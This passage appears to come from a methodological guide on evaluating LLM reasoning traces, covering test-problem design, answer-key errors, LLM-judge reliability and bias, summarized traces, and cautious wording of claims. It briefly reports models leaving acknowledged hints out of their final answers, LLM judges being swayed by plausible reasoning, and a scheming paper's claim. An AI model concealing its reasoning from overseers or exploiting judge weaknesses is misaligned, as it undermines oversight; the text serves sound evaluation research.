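New problems should include some where the insight applies and some where it only seems to. DeepSeek's equation, √(a − √(a + x)) = x, is a good starting point. Treating *a* as the unknown works there because the quadratic formula puts (2x + 1)² under the root, and that is a perfect square. The trick also works for

√(a + √(a − x)) = x

where the expression under the root is (2x − 1)². But if the x inside the original equation becomes 2x, giving

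√(a − √(a + 2x)) = x

the expression is 4x² + 8x + 1, which is not a perfect square, and the trick no longer splits the equation into simple parts. A model that has understood why the trick works should use it on the first variant and give it up fairly quickly on the second. One that has memorized the solution will probably try to force it onto both. A few dozen such pairs would be much stronger evidence than any remark in a trace.

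Evaluators also need to check the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues took their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of very hard questions. Of the 99 they reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. If the key has an error, a model that switches to the correct answer can be marked wrong. Where possible, an evaluator should test the answer directly, for example by putting numbers into the original equation.

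A solution can reach the right answer despite a reasoning error. In Yeadon and colleagues' final set, 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers (16%) contained such an error. Testing a claim about a particular step therefore requires checking that step.

### Using LLM judges

Nobody can read 100,000 traces, so most studies use keyword filters, LLM judges or both. Keyword filters take little compute and give the same result every time, but they match words regardless of what they mean in context. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's list includes "cannot be", which is common in ordinary mathematics, and they relied on GPT-4o to remove such cases. Jia and Mu began with a rule that treated "wait" and "actually" as signs of self-correction. When these words appeared in text that Jia and Mu had planted, the rule counted them as the model correcting itself. A classifier trained on Gemma's activations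 matched the rule's labels 99.9% of the time, but this fell to 75.0% after an LLM judge relabeled the traces, so the near-perfect score was partly an artifact of the rule's labels.

An LLM judge with a rubric can assess what follows the phrase, but the result then depends on the rubric. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces in which a planted hint had changed the answer. The share classified as acknowledging the hint was 74.4% with keyword patterns alone, 82.6% with a panel of LLM judges added for unclear cases, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4. Young recommends that researchers publish their full judge prompts and report the range of results from several methods.

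Researchers usually measure a judge's reliability with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when events are rare. If two judges each labeled a random 2% of traces as shifts, they would agree on 96% of traces, nearly always because both said no. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried five wordings of their judge prompt on mathematics traces, and the labels agreed at least 98% of the time. The kappas were 0.66 to 0.77, which is respectable but much less impressive than the raw agreement.

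They also compared GPT-4o with the majority vote of human annotators and got a kappa of 0.79. With only 20 traces, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The annotators agreed with one another much less, with an average kappa of 0.42. The published figures imply that roughly half of the 20 traces counted as shifts, compared with about 2% in the full data, so the test can't show what share of the traces GPT-4o flagged in the full data were real shifts. People could estimate that share by labeling a random sample of the flagged traces.

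One of the 20 traces shows how doubtful such labels can be. The problem asks how many values *a* can take if *a* and *b* have greatest common divisor 210 and least common multiple 210³, with *a* less than *b*. The model misses that 7 divides 210, concludes that *a* = *b*, notes that this contradicts the question, and starts to consider "all combinations". Its final answer is infinitely many values, but the right answer is 8. GPT-4o labeled this trace as a shift. That label is defensible, but a reader looking for a clear change of method might well reject it.

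Agreement is higher for coarse labels than for fine ones. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a judge only had to decide whether a whole trace mainly tried to solve a problem or declared it unsolvable, and its kappa with each of two people was 0.94. For self-correction, pairs of judges in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) had kappas between 0.53 and 0.82. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step came first. In *BiasTrace* (2026), researchers chose their judge using one set of human labels, tested it on another, and dropped two labels whose kappa stayed below 0.3. Anyone studying insight could test a judge this way, and might have to drop "insight" as a label.

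Judges can also agree and all be wrong, because they all tend to believe plausible accounts. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers with and without the reasoning behind them. In one set of factual questions, only 23% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of all the answers without the reasoning and 88% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer with the reasoning, 19% instead of 43%, and its overall accuracy improved, but it then rejected 44% of the right answers. Stronger judges help, but even they accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1. Explanations can also mislead judges without being designed to. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), ordinary explanations shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

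Hiding the outcome removes another source of bias. Yeadon and colleagues had LLM judges look for reasoning errors, sometimes with a reference answer described as known to be correct. A true reference answer made the judges look much better overall. They caught more errors in solutions with wrong answers, where a judge just has to notice that the answers differ, but they were no better at catching reasoning errors in solutions with right answers.

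The researchers then changed the reference answer without changing the solutions. When they presented a solution's own wrong answer as correct, the judges flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer. When they paired a sound solution with a false reference answer, the judges flagged errors 58 points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judges placed the error in an intermediate step, where there was none. A judge told that a trace succeeded might invent an insight just as readily, although this experiment did not test that. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, GPT-4o received the right answer with every trace it labeled, and high agreement between judges would not reveal any bias this caused.

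A judge that labels shifts should see the problem and the trace up to shortly after the suspected shift, but not the final answer, the reference answer or the model's name. A program can grade the answer separately. Asking the judge to explain its labels is a poor safeguard, since *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that LLM judges often rely on superficial cues that they don't acknowledge.

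### When the raw trace or the activations are missing

Users of many commercial models get only a summary of the trace. According to Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, Gemini returns its reasoning in encrypted form with an optional summary, and a simple request may produce no summary. Summaries also leave out a lot. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) examined summaries from Claude models that were about a fifth as long as the reasoning.

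An evaluator with only summaries can still test the model on varied problems and check its answers, which gives strong evidence of ability. Counting phrases is pointless, because the summarizer may have removed or added them. A summary also can't show where in the trace a shift occurred, or what the model would have answered just before it. The evaluator can partly make up for this by summarizing raw traces from an open-weight model, then counting how many known shifts survive and how many shifts appear only in the summaries. This gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, because a commercial summarizer may behave differently. The developer has both the raw traces and the summaries, so it could publish the actual rate.

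A summary may also help some readers more than others. Yeadon and colleagues cite an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues of how well reader models could predict whether an answer was right. How much summaries and traces helped depended substantially on the reader model's strength and on whether it could see the question.

An evaluator who sees only the final answer misses most of what a trace discloses. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), when the trace acknowledged a hint given to the model, the answer omitted it 55.4% of the time. The reverse, where the answer acknowledged the hint but the trace didn't, occurred at a rate of 0.5%. An explanation in the answer is therefore fairly good evidence that the trace contains it too, but its absence from the answer is poor evidence that the trace also lacks it.

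An evaluator who has the full text but not the activations is much less limited. Forced answering and resampling need only a way to restart the model from a partial trace, which open-weight models always allow but a commercial service may not. The evaluator can't look for an internal signal that changes before the word that marks a shift, or alter that signal to see whether the word disappears. The evidence can therefore support a claim that the shift changed the outcome, but not a claim about what inside the model caused the shift.

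### Wording the claim

Summerfield and colleagues warn against mentalistic language that goes beyond the evidence. They quote an earlier scheming paper's claim that its "transcripts generally make it very clear that models understand that they are scheming". A transcript can show that a model wrote about a plan, but saying that the model understood the plan is a further claim. Similarly, saying that a model noticed an error goes further than saying that it wrote about one.

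| Wording | What it claims | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "The model wrote that it had found an error" | The trace contains words to that effect | The raw trace |
| "The model corrected an error" | Earlier text was wrong and later text put it right | An identified error and a checked correction |
| "The model changed its method" | The method after the phrase differs from the one before | A definition fixed in advance |
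| "The change helped" | Success was more likely than without the change | Resampling from just before it |
| "The model realized that its method was wrong" | The method was wrong, and an internal change that tracked this led to the new text | All of the above that apply, plus evidence from the activations |

"The model wrote that it had found an error" is true even if there was no error, or if the model would have written the same words after a correct line. "The model realized its method was wrong" implies that the method was wrong, since nobody can realize something false. It also implies that the model had not registered the problem before, that it then did, and that this is why the text changed. Many readers will also infer a conscious experience, which none of the ten steps can test. "Noticed", "saw" and "discovered" have much the same effect.

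A writer who uses "realized" as shorthand can define it as an internal change that corresponds to a real error and changes the text, then give evidence for each part. R1's trace about the `print` statement comes closest to meeting this definition, because the stated reason, the answer and the probe's prediction all changed together. But nobody altered the activations to test whether the internal change caused the new text.

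Anyone who quotes a trace in a paper, or in the system card that a developer publishes with a new model, should state how many traces they searched, how they chose the one they quote, and whether the text is raw, abridged or a summary.

A plainer verb is enough for most published examples. A report can state without qualification that LLaMA 3.3 70B corrected the planted error in Eliza's overtime rate, because the error is known and the correction removes it. For R1-Zero's famous excerpt, a report can state that the model wrote that it had reached an aha moment, then went back to the beginning of the problem.
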